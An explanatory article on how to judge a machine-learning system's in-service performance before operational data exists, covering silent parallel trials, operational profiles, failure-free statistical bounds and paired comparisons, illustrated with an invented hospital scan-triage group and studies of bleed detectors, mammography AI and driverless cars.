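# Assuring a machine-learning system's performance in service before operational data exists: parallel trials and predictive assurance

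## The problem: judging a system that has no record of use

A machine-learning system is software that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such systems to analyse brain scans, carmakers build them into cameras that read road signs, and companies use them to answer customers. Someone has to approve each system before it is used, and that decision depends on its in-service performance, which is how well it does its job in real use rather than in tests. But a system that has never been used has no record from which the approver could judge this.

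Two methods can substitute for a record of use. In a parallel trial, the new system runs on live inputs alongside the people or older software now doing the job, but its outputs affect nothing. Predictive assurance justifies a claim about in-service performance with other evidence, such as tests, simulation, recorded inputs or the history of earlier systems. Live evidence is scarce even for approved products. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues reviewed the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early December 2025. They could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial and found three that anyone had evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

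### An invented hospital group, and some terms

Suppose a hospital group reads 50,000 head scans a year, and 500 of them (1%) show an urgent finding. Existing practice, meaning the people, procedures or older system now doing the job, misses 4% of the urgent findings, or 20 a year. Five scans a year (1 in 10,000) show a rare finding that is usually fatal if missed. A supplier offers the group a model that would sort incoming scans so that radiologists first read the ones it marks as urgent. The model has never run in any of the group's hospitals.

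The group is invented, but its numbers are close to real ones. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital and found bleeding in 4.5% of them. The first radiologist to read each scan, typically a resident, missed 24 of the 176 bleeds. The second, a board-certified radiologist, missed 8, or 4.5%. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a review of 38 studies, which found that software that reordered the reading queue cut turnaround time by 43.7%, against 7.6% for software that only displayed a notice. But reordering also creates a danger, because an urgent scan that the model wrongly marks as routine may wait longer than it does today.

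In engineering, a *demand* is an occasion on which a system must give an answer or act. For the hospital group, each scan is one demand. The *operational profile* describes which kinds of demand a system meets in use and how often each occurs. The group's coarsest profile is 1% urgent scans and 99% others. A useful profile divides demands more finely, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends dividing them by whatever predicts their difficulty.

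To decide whether the system failed on a given demand, someone has to establish the *ground truth*, the right answer for that case, independently of the system. In Stockholm, two radiologists and three AI tools assessed every scan, and experts reviewed the images if any of the five had reported or suspected a bleed. If all five found nothing, the researchers counted the scan as clear, so the figures would leave out any bleed that all five missed.

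Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, combines these ideas in a formula that comes from work on the reliability of traditional software:

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the share of demand x in the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that demand and 0 if it does not. If x stands for a kind of demand, F(x) is the failure rate within that kind. The sum runs over every demand the system will receive. Two users of the same program can have quite different chances of seeing it fail, because their operational profiles can differ.

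A detector's overall detection rate depends on the mix of cases it is given. In a Geneva study, *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial bleed detector on 2,153 emergency head scans. It found 69.2% of the bleeds in a single place and 95.2% of those in several places. Single-site bleeds made up 43.2% of the total, so the overall detection rate was 0.432 × 69.2% + 0.568 × 95.2%, or 84%. In a hospital where 70% of bleeds were single-site, the same software, with the same two rates, would find only 77%.

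### Why a test score is not enough

Developers normally test a finished model on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of the training set. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) places this step between training and deployment. The test checks whether the model can handle new inputs, and a model that does badly goes back for more data or more training. But testers may have chosen some of the held-out cases to probe a known weakness, and the rest may not match the mix of cases in any real hospital.

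Zhao connects this to an old distinction in software engineering between testing to find faults and testing to decide on acceptance. Fault-finders favour hard and suspicious cases, while acceptance testers need cases as they will occur in use, because users care how often a fault causes trouble. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each surfaced roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that surfaces every five years would lower it by 0.2.

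A model's score on held-out data can exceed its performance in live use. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) reports both for a bleed detector built at Oslo University Hospital. On 70 held-out scans with bleeds, version 2 found 98.6% and version 3 found all of them. On the 154 bleeds that radiologists confirmed among emergency patients over three summer months, version 2 found 83.1% and version 3 found 90.3%, missing 15. The held-out test favoured the model in several ways. Half the bleeds came from a public collection, the patients were on average nine years younger than the live ones, and the developers had also used the held-out set to choose which version to deploy. The 90.3% may also be too high, because version 3's training included 40 scans that radiologists had annotated during the same live evaluation.

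Differences in the inputs also change what a score means. Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, applied another commercial detector to 844 consecutive emergency scans in Denmark. The FDA clearance for that version gave a sensitivity (the share of bleeds found) of 89.9% and a specificity (the share of clear scans correctly left unflagged) of 94.3%, compared with 87.3% and 74% in Denmark. The sample included only 63 bleeds, so the small drop in sensitivity could easily be chance. The drop in specificity was too large to explain that way, and only about one in five of the detector's alarms was for a real bleed.

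That is partly because bleeds appeared in only 7.5% of the Danish scans, against 52% in two earlier studies of the product. If the product had matched its clearance figures exactly, 94% of its alarms would have been correct at a prevalence of 52%, but only 56% at 7.5%. In the invented hospital group, where 1% of scans are urgent, a model with those figures would raise about 450 true alarms and 2,800 false ones a year.

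Equipment changes too. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023. They had set its threshold, the score above which it recommends recalling a woman for further tests, on images from 2016. At the two screening services involved, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Yet it ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as it had in the older data, with an area under the curve, the standard measure of ranking, of 0.98 both times. An overall accuracy figure can therefore stay high while the system's decisions go wrong. The researchers attributed the excess recalls to a shift between the 2016 data and the 2023 patients and images. In their older data, they had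 already seen a newer machine from one manufacturer raise the recall rate to 10.9%, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor.

The data available to the model can also differ in service, because a live record fills up gradually, whereas a test set is complete before it is used. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that a model relying on the results of medical tests may lack key inputs until a doctor suspects the illness and orders those tests, although a warning would be most useful before then.

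A system's performance in service also depends on how people respond to its output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a milder effect, with false findings strongly swaying inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones.

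Pairing people with a good model does not reliably improve results. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed six clinical settings and found that, across them, clinicians with a model did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes a study of nearly 10,000 head scans in which radiologists became neither significantly more accurate nor significantly faster with an AI triage tool. Testing the models alone, even on representative cases, would not have predicted these results.

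### When the operational data is missing

The plainest situation is a new system. Nobody has used it anywhere, and every claim about its performance in service is a forecast.

The lack of a record is easier to overlook when an existing system has been changed, because the old version's record seems to apply. Zhao notes that a change in software, hardware, configuration or environment can invalidate an earlier reliability claim. Such changes are routine for language models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) mentions providers releasing new versions, organisations adjusting their prompts (the standing instructions to the model) and document collections changing over time. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers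 struggle to generalise from particular tests. A change can also be for the better. In Oslo, retraining with just 40 additional scans was accompanied by a rise of seven percentage points in live sensitivity, which no one could have predicted from the old version's record.

The remaining situation is a known system used in a new place. When Pedrini and colleagues compared their result with five other studies of the same vendor's software, sensitivity ranged from 68.2% to 92.3%. The studies differed in method as well as in patients, so the spread overstates the effect of moving the software alone, but a hospital could only guess which figure in that range to plan with. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why errors may increase after a move. Training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by accepting more errors on rare cases. If a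 system trained at a university hospital moves to one that treats military veterans or rural patients, cases that used to be rare may become common, and the error rate rises.

Regulatory approval is not enough to establish how well a system will perform. All three tools in the Stockholm comparison had European and American clearance, but on the same scans they found 61%, 64% and 90% of the bleeds.

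### Two ways around the circle

The approver can't wait for operational data, because collecting it requires the operation they have been asked to allow. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, hold that the use of machine learning in safety-related tasks depends on showing that it will be safe before it goes into operation. The National Academies say that some safety problems become apparent only once a system is running in the real world. Both claims seem right, so the approver has to judge whether the system is safe before some of its safety problems can be seen.

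Waiting would also be slow. The invented hospital group sees its rare finding five times a year. If the model wrongly marked one in ten of those scans as routine, the group could expect one such error every two years, and would learn of it from a patient who had been harmed.

A parallel trial breaks the circle by running the system without acting on its outputs. In medicine this is usually called a silent trial, and McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation" as alternatives; software engineers and carmakers call it shadow mode. *STEP* (2026) defines it as running a frozen system, one that nobody alters during the trial, on live clinical data in its intended setting while clinicians cannot see its predictions. It cites a review that found 75 such evaluations in 16 countries. In the Geneva study, a typical example,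 each emergency head scan over three months went to the on-call resident as usual and also to the software, whose results were stored where the radiologists could not see them. The residents found 96.4% of the bleeds and the software 84%, although the software flagged six of the twelve that the residents missed. No patient's care depended on the software, but a trial with hidden outputs cannot show how doctors would have responded to them. It also contains only the cases that happen to arrive, and three months at the invented group would bring in about one scan with the rare finding. Such a trial can therefore reveal little about rare failures, meaning those so infrequent that a trial of practical length would probably contain none.

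Predictive assurance uses evidence that already exists, or that testers can produce without live running, to argue how a system will perform in use. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a road-sign detector for a self-driving car. The car may enter a junction at speed if the detector misses a stop sign, or drive at twice the limit if it mistakes a 30 mph sign for a 60 mph one. The engineers use such hazards to work out what the detector must achieve. They cannot photograph every sign in every condition, so they show that their training and test images cover the conditions in which the car will drive. They then test the detector on images it has not seen and argue that the results will carry over once it is installed in the car. Together, these steps produce an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will perform as claimed in a stated setting.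 Engineers can use this approach to look for dangers that a short trial would never meet. But the conclusion is only as good as the link between the tests and actual use, and that link can be weak. The Oslo detector found every bleed in the held-out scans but then missed about one in ten among live patients.

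## State the claim and count the evidence it needs

The supplier tells the hospital group that its model works well enough to sort scans, which is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the failure, the unit of use over which to count failures, the conditions of use, and the confidence the approver wants. The group might ask for 95% confidence that the model marks fewer than 4% of urgent scans as routine, on head scans from its own hospitals with their present scanners and patients. The 4% is the share of urgent findings that current practice misses.

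If the model marks an urgent scan as routine, a radiologist still reads it later, but a finding the radiologist overlooks may never be discovered. Suppose the group treats these two failures as equally bad. That is strict on the model, but it lets everyone count a single kind of failure.

The unit matters because the same performance can look different in different units. A model that misses 4% of urgent scans misses 0.04% of all scans, because one scan in a hundred is urgent. The safety data published by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, include a real example. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi fleet's record includes every crash that one of its cars is in, so the second figure is the fair benchmark. Using the first would make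 the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

The conditions belong in the claim because reliability depends on the operational profile. Littlewood (2000) warns in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the standard statistical models cannot predict how a program will perform under one selection of cases from measurements made under another.

Having 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test this clean would happen at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, as many readers assume. Nobody can work out that chance without some opinion of the system from before the test.

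### An absolute target, or no worse than today

Safety engineers often set a numerical target in advance. Littlewood gives two examples: the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and aircraft flight controls may have to meet a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. With an absolute target, the approver needs no data on existing practice, but someone has to justify the number.

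The claim "no worse than existing practice" is easier to defend but harder to measure, because the benchmark changes over time and is itself an estimate. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, compared self-driving cars with human drivers, whose death rate in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, down from 1.73 in 1994. If the hospital group's 4% miss rate came from 20 misses among one year's 500 urgent findings, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6%.

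If the new system is exactly as good as the old one, no amount of data will prove it better, and Kalra and Paddock show that the required mileage grows without limit as the difference shrinks. To test a claim of "no worse", testers therefore often agree on a margin and check whether the new system is worse by at most that much. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The group could, for instance, choose a margin of 5%.

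### The failure-free bound

Suppose the model fails on a share *p* of demands, and that each demand is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* demands without failing is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough demands to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Conversely, after *n* demands without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n.

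*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same rule for industrial safety software, with 99% confidence requiring 4.6/p instead of 3/p. At 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes accepts for vehicle components, the count drops to 0.7/p. An approver who hears that a system "met its target" should ask at what confidence, because 99% confidence requires more than six times as much evidence as 50%.

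Failures during the test increase the sample size needed. The sample must be large enough that the chance of seeing that many failures *or fewer* is 5% or less, which the tester calculates by adding up the binomial probabilities.

| Misses seen | Cases needed to bound the rate at *p* | Urgent findings needed to show under 4% | Rare findings needed to show under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 74 (about 2 months) | 29 (almost 6 years) |
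| 1 | 4.7/p | 117 (about 3 months) | 46 (9 years) |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 156 (about 4 months) | 61 (12 years) |

With ten misses, the count is about 17/p. The group has to choose its row before the trial starts. Suppose it plans for 74 clean cases, sees a miss and extends the trial to 117, then sees another miss and extends it again. This gives a bad model several chances to pass, so the actual confidence is below 95%.

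### What three months can show

A three-month trial at the group would include 12,500 scans, of which about 125 would show an urgent finding. If the model missed none of them, the group could put the miss rate below 3/125, or 2.4%, which would comfortably meet the claim.

But a good model could easily fail the same trial. With 125 urgent findings, the group can show a rate below 4% only if it sees at most one miss. A model that truly misses 2%, half as many as existing practice, would have a 28% chance of passing, and one that misses 1% would have a 64% chance. Good models are more likely to pass a larger trial. Over a full year, with 500 urgent findings, the group could allow 12 misses, and the 2% model would have about an 80% chance of passing.

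Smaller improvements take much longer to prove. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock use, a model with a fifth fewer misses than existing practice would need roughly 3,100 urgent findings, or six years, to have an 80% chance of proving itself better. (The group can reduce that by comparing the model and its radiologists on the same scans.)

Three months is far too short to measure the miss rate for the rare finding. The group expects 1.25 cases in 12,500 scans, and there is a 29% chance that none will appear. If one case appears and the model catches it, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 95%. If two appear and it catches both, the bound is 78%. Even a model that missed half of these findings would be more likely than not to finish the trial without missing one. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10% requires 29 cases without a miss, which would take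 almost six years at five cases a year.

A clean record is also a weaker forecast than it sounds. Littlewood describes a result he and Lorenzo Strigini published in 1993, that a system which has run without failure for some period has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another period of the same length. This follows if every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test. After a clean run of length *t*, the chance of surviving a further *s* is then t/(t + s), which is one half when *s* equals *t*. So if the model misses nothing among 125 urgent findings, it has about an even chance of missing nothing among the next 125, and about one chance in five of missing nothing among the following year's 500. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on what the assessor assumed beforehand, and well-founded earlier evidence can improve the odds.

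### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of arithmetic to the strictest targets. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, and assumed its failures arrive at a constant rate. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, 114,000 years if they ran ten, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

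One failure would also be weak evidence. If the testers accepted a 5% risk of rejecting a good system, they would have about a 50% risk of accepting one ten times worse. Waiting for three failures would cut the risk of accepting the worse system to about 2%, but a test of 10,000 copies would then take 342 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined shortcuts, such as extrapolating from the failure rates seen during debugging. In a 1982 experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one fix to under 0.1% after six. If that trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

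Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version failed once in a million inputs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But experiments have contradicted the independence assumption. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and saw far more shared errors than independence would predict. Littlewood's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the next version is more likely to fail too.

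Multiplying a model's miss rate by a radiologist's to get the miss rate of the pair makes the same mistake, because it assumes that the two fail independently. In the Geneva trial, the software found 84% of all bleeds, so under that assumption it should have caught about ten of the twelve that the residents missed, but it caught six.

Cars have less demanding safety targets than aircraft controls, but Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about them. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from the same failure-free bound, 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the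 fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating a real 20% improvement on human drivers, it would need 11 billion miles and about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known exactly, which they say keeps the required mileage as low as possible.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), one of several critiques of *Driving to Safety*, objects that RAND and others used the normal (bell-curve) distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This is true but has little effect on the headline figures. The 275 million miles come from the binomial distribution, and the 8.8 and 11 billion miles would each involve nearly a hundred deaths, enough for the normal approximation to hold. The error would matter more for the hospital group. For the model that misses 2%, the group would need about 310 urgent findings by the RAND formula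 but about 500 by an exact calculation.

The time needed is easier to reduce than the mileage. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. Ten hospital groups like the invented one could collect 29 rare findings in about seven months, provided their patients and scanners were similar enough for the findings to be pooled.

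Another approach is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths, as Bishop (2016) proposed in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* He argued that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths, and that about a million miles would be enough to show that their crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers. The weak point is the assumption that driverless cars' crashes will be as severe, on average, as human drivers' crashes.

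Ten years later, Waymo's driving record provides a check on this. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The drop in injury crashes, the more common event, did correctly indicate a drop in severe ones. But the mix of crashes changed, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. A system whose mix shifted towards severe crashes could look safer by Bishop's measure and kill more people. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

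Small counts can mislead even in a large programme. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined an earlier 50 million driverless miles with 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

### What the count takes for granted

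All of these figures depend on conditions that cannot be checked by arithmetic. Ladkin and Littlewood list these conditions for safety software: one demand must not affect the outcome of another, the chance of failure must stay constant, future inputs must follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, and the testers must detect every failure.

Littlewood explains that failures occur by chance because the inputs arrive by chance. A frozen model always gives the same answer to the same scan, but nobody knows when the next scan it gets wrong will arrive.

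The bound requires independent demands, but scans are not always independent. A patient with a bleed may have a second scan the next day, and one badly set scanner may spoil a whole afternoon's images. If the 125 urgent findings were nearly all pairs of scans from the same patients, and the model always got both scans of a pair right or both wrong, the group would have only about 62 independent cases. With no misses, its bound would be 4.8% instead of 2.4%, and the claim would fail. Software that carries something over from one input to the next also breaks the condition. To deal with this, Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything between two resets as a single demand. For a chatbot, that would mean counting whole conversations instead of single answers, which leaves the tester with far fewer cases.

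Any repair might introduce a new fault, and Littlewood sees no limit to the harm a bad repair could do. So he recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last fix. If the supplier updated the model two months into the trial, the group could count only about 42 urgent findings, and its best possible bound would be about 7%.

That rule is impractical for many developers. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because, it argues, splitting them would leave too little data for each. It relies on a separate process to approve each new release. Its pooled figures therefore describe the service's history better than the latest version. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant rate might be a fair first approximation if a simple safety subsystem that does not learn catches most of the dangerous errors, keeping the overall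 rate steady while the learned part changes. They add that steady accident rates in past data are not enough to justify this assumption.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the operational profile stay fixed: the distribution of future inputs must be identical to the recorded one, not just "very similar". In their example, one particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, and the recorded history doesn't contain that combination. If the new user's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail repeatedly, even though the inputs match the record in every other respect. Taken literally, their standard would rule out almost every hospital trial, because the patients change from year to year. The group can reasonably ask instead that the trial scans be a fair sample of the scans to come.

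A change in the mix of cases would have lowered the Geneva detector's score, and it could also make the group's claim false. Suppose the model misses 1% of common urgent findings and 11% of an unusual kind that makes up a tenth of all urgent findings, so that it misses 2% overall. If a new referral agreement raised the unusual kind's share to three tenths, the same model would miss 4% and would no longer be better than existing practice.

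*Perfect detection of failures* may be the hardest condition for the group to meet. If it treats its radiologists' reports as the ground truth, it won't count any finding that both they and the model miss. At a miss rate of 4%, the radiologists would overlook about five of the 125 urgent findings. If the model missed the same five and no others, the group would record 120 urgent findings, no misses and an upper bound of 2.5%, although the model's true miss rate was 4%.

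### Modest targets are within reach

Those who defend quantifying software reliability mostly accept the argument about extreme targets, but reply that many useful targets are not extreme. The target for Sizewell B was one failure in 1,000 demands, which takes about 4,600 failure-free demands to demonstrate at 99% confidence. The original target was one in 10,000, which takes about 46,000, and engineers ran a test of that size on the protection software after the station was licensed. Littlewood also distinguishes what engineers can achieve from what they can demonstrate beforehand. Some aircraft have proved as safe as their makers said, though no test could have shown this before they flew.

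Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that declining to give a failure rate for software does harm. When safety analysts lack one, they sometimes enter an absurdly low figure. As a result, money and effort go to the mechanical parts, even if the software is the weaker component. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would prevent this.

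Ashmore also shows that some software can be tested quickly on a huge scale. His team's automated rig ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would run the 4.6 million cases needed for a one-in-a-million claim, at 99% confidence, in under eight minutes. The test cases must reflect the inputs the software will meet in use, and the rig must be able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones automatically. His rig did this by running a formal specification as a program and comparing the result with the software's output. No such specification exists for a head scan, so an expert has to settle each case. For the hospital group, the effort of testing therefore depends more on establishing the ground truth than on running the model.

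## Set up the parallel trial

The hospital group now has a testable claim and knows roughly how many urgent findings the test needs. It still has to run the model alongside its radiologists and compare the two fairly. Before the first scan, it has to make most of the decisions that determine whether the comparison is fair.

### Freeze the version and connect it to live scans

The supplier starts by freezing the model's learned parameters, the threshold above which it marks a scan as urgent, and the code that prepares each image, because changing any of them can change the answers. *STEP* describes software that three institutions have used to run silent trials in pathology. The software computes an identifier for each job from the slide and the model's name and version, so researchers don't accidentally run the same slide twice and can always tell which version produced a result.

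Scans should reach the model through the connection it would use in service, because an archive can differ from a live feed. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a year-long silent trial at the University of Michigan of a model that predicts which inpatients will catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection. The team had trained the model on a research database that received records between a day and a week late. They had to build a second set of connections, with a delay of under eight hours, to make daily predictions. They also had to change how they identified inpatients, because the codes in the research data could change during a stay.

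The live feed also contains scans that a tidy test set leaves out, such as repeats, children's scans and images blurred by movement. The group has to decide beforehand how to count them. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a bleed detector on past scans from a Berlin trauma centre and 17 hospitals in its network. Forty-six scans were excluded because of poor image quality, leaving 4,946. That is reasonable in a study of the software, but the group's radiologists have to read such scans too. If the model can't process an urgent scan, the group should count it as a miss.

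### Hide the output and log everything

The model's marks must not reach the reading queue or anyone who reads head scans. At Michigan, the scores went to a secure server that only the researchers could open. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes an alert, never shown on screen, that started the model when a doctor ordered a test. Even occasional leaks matter, because a radiologist who learns that the model keeps finding small bleeds under the skull may start looking there, and the group would no longer be measuring existing practice.

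The log should start from the list of scans the hospitals took, rather than from the model's outputs, because, as *STEP* explains, a trial can fail before the model runs, if the software never identifies an eligible case, or afterwards, if the result comes too late to be useful. For each scan, the group needs the times at which the scanner finished, the model received the images, the model produced its result and the radiologist opened the scan. It also needs the version, the score, any error message and the radiologist's report. If the group keeps the score as well as the urgent-or-routine mark, it can later work out how a different threshold would have performed, although it would need fresh scans to confirm the new threshold.

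### Establish the ground truth independently

*High Time for Pathology AI* lists three sources of ground truth: agreement among several experts, additional laboratory tests, and what later happened to the patient. No panel of experts has time to read 12,500 scans, so researchers usually send it only a selection. Järlevi and colleagues selected the 385 scans out of 3,902 that had any reported or suspected bleed. Kundisch and colleagues had neuroradiologists review only the 162 scans on which the software and the radiology report disagreed. The neuroradiologists saw neither answer, which kept them from siding with a colleague.

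The shortcut does little harm when the only question is which of the two is better, because a finding that both miss would count equally against both. But it makes both look more accurate than they are. Re-reading a random sample of the scans that both called clear is a poor remedy. If the model and the radiologists both missed one urgent finding in the three months, a sample of 1,000 of these scans would have less than one chance in ten of including it. Searching for return visits, repeat scans and deaths covers every patient, although treatment can alter or hide those outcomes. A second detector can also help. In Stockholm, eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed were found because at least one of the three AI tools flagged them.

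### Fix the subgroups and the stopping rule

The group should name in advance the kinds of scan it will report separately. If it tries twenty subgroups afterwards, it can expect about one to look significantly different by chance. It should consider factors that might make the model or the radiologists perform worse, such as the scanner, the hospital, the patient's age and the type of finding. It should also include time of day, because 25 of the 29 bleeds that the Berlin radiologists missed and the software caught came outside regular working hours.

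The stopping rule sets when the trial ends, either on a date or after a given number of urgent findings. It should also list the events that would end the trial early, such as a change of version or a feed that stays broken for weeks. A promising interim result should not end the trial early unless the group has planned for it.

### Decide what happens when the model catches a miss

Sooner or later the model will correctly mark a scan as urgent after a radiologist has reported it as clear. The group needs a rule for such disagreements before the trial starts. For example, an expert outside the treating team could read each disputed scan within hours and phone the patient's doctor if they confirm a finding. The radiologist's signed report would still count as a miss, so the call wouldn't distort the accuracy comparison. The group can mix in scans that both the model and the radiologist called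 clear, to keep the expert from guessing which ones the model flagged.

The expert's workload depends on how many false alarms the model raises. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* reports an audit of 2,916 past head scans at the Alfred Hospital in Australia. The software flagged 20 scans that radiologists had reported as clear. Ten were false alarms and one was unclear. Of the nine real bleeds, two appeared in separate reports and three were normal after surgery, so radiologists had missed four. If scans were flagged at the same rate, the invented group's expert would read about 86 in three months, or roughly one a day. A model that only matched the clearance figures quoted earlier, with 2,800 false alarms a year, would add nearly eight a day.

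If the review comes later, the group also has to decide which patients to contact. In Berlin, two neurosurgeons reviewed the bleeds missing from the reports. They considered each bleed's size and location, the time since the scan, any readmission and the use of blood thinners to decide whether the patient needed a call.

### Compare the two on the same cases

Because the model and the radiologists judge the same scans, the group can compare them case by case. Suppose its urgent findings divide as follows.

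| Urgent findings | After three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 119 | 476 |
| Model alone catches | 4 | 16 |
| Practice alone catches | 1 | 4 |
| Both miss | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 125 | 500 |

After three months, existing practice has missed five findings (4%) and the model has missed two (1.6%). Findings that both catch or both miss don't affect the difference between them, so McNemar's exact test uses only the five findings on which they disagree.

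If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, as likely to favour one as the other. The chance that five tosses split 4 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 5) / 2⁵ = 0.375

Equally good readers would produce a split this lopsided more than a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the model is better. Even a 5-to-0 split would give p = 0.0625, above the conventional limit of 0.05, so no trial with only five disagreements can pass the test. After a year the split is 16 to 4, and

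p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ = 0.012

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways 20 tosses can give practice zero, one, two, three or four wins. Equally good readers would now produce such a split about once in 85 trials.

Pairing makes good use of scarce findings. If the group had instead sent half its urgent scans to the model and half to the radiologists, it would expect four misses in 250 against ten in 250 at the same miss rates. The standard exact test for two separate samples would then give p of about 0.17, so the result from the same 500 patients would have been inconclusive.

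The three-month result can still support a claim of "no worse". Practice alone caught one of the 125 findings, so by the earlier table of sample sizes, the group can be 95% confident that such findings make up less than 3.8% of the total. The model's miss rate can't exceed practice's by more than that share. If the group's 5% margin means five percentage points, the model has passed. But that margin would let the miss rate more than double from its present 4%, so passing is weak evidence that the model is no worse.

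Repeated testing inflates the error rate here too. Suppose two equally good readers disagree five times each quarter. The group would wrongly declare a winner 4.1% of the time if it tested once at the end of the year, and 6.5% of the time if it tested every quarter. If it instead plans a single interim check after ten disagreements, and stops only if all ten favour the same side, that check adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

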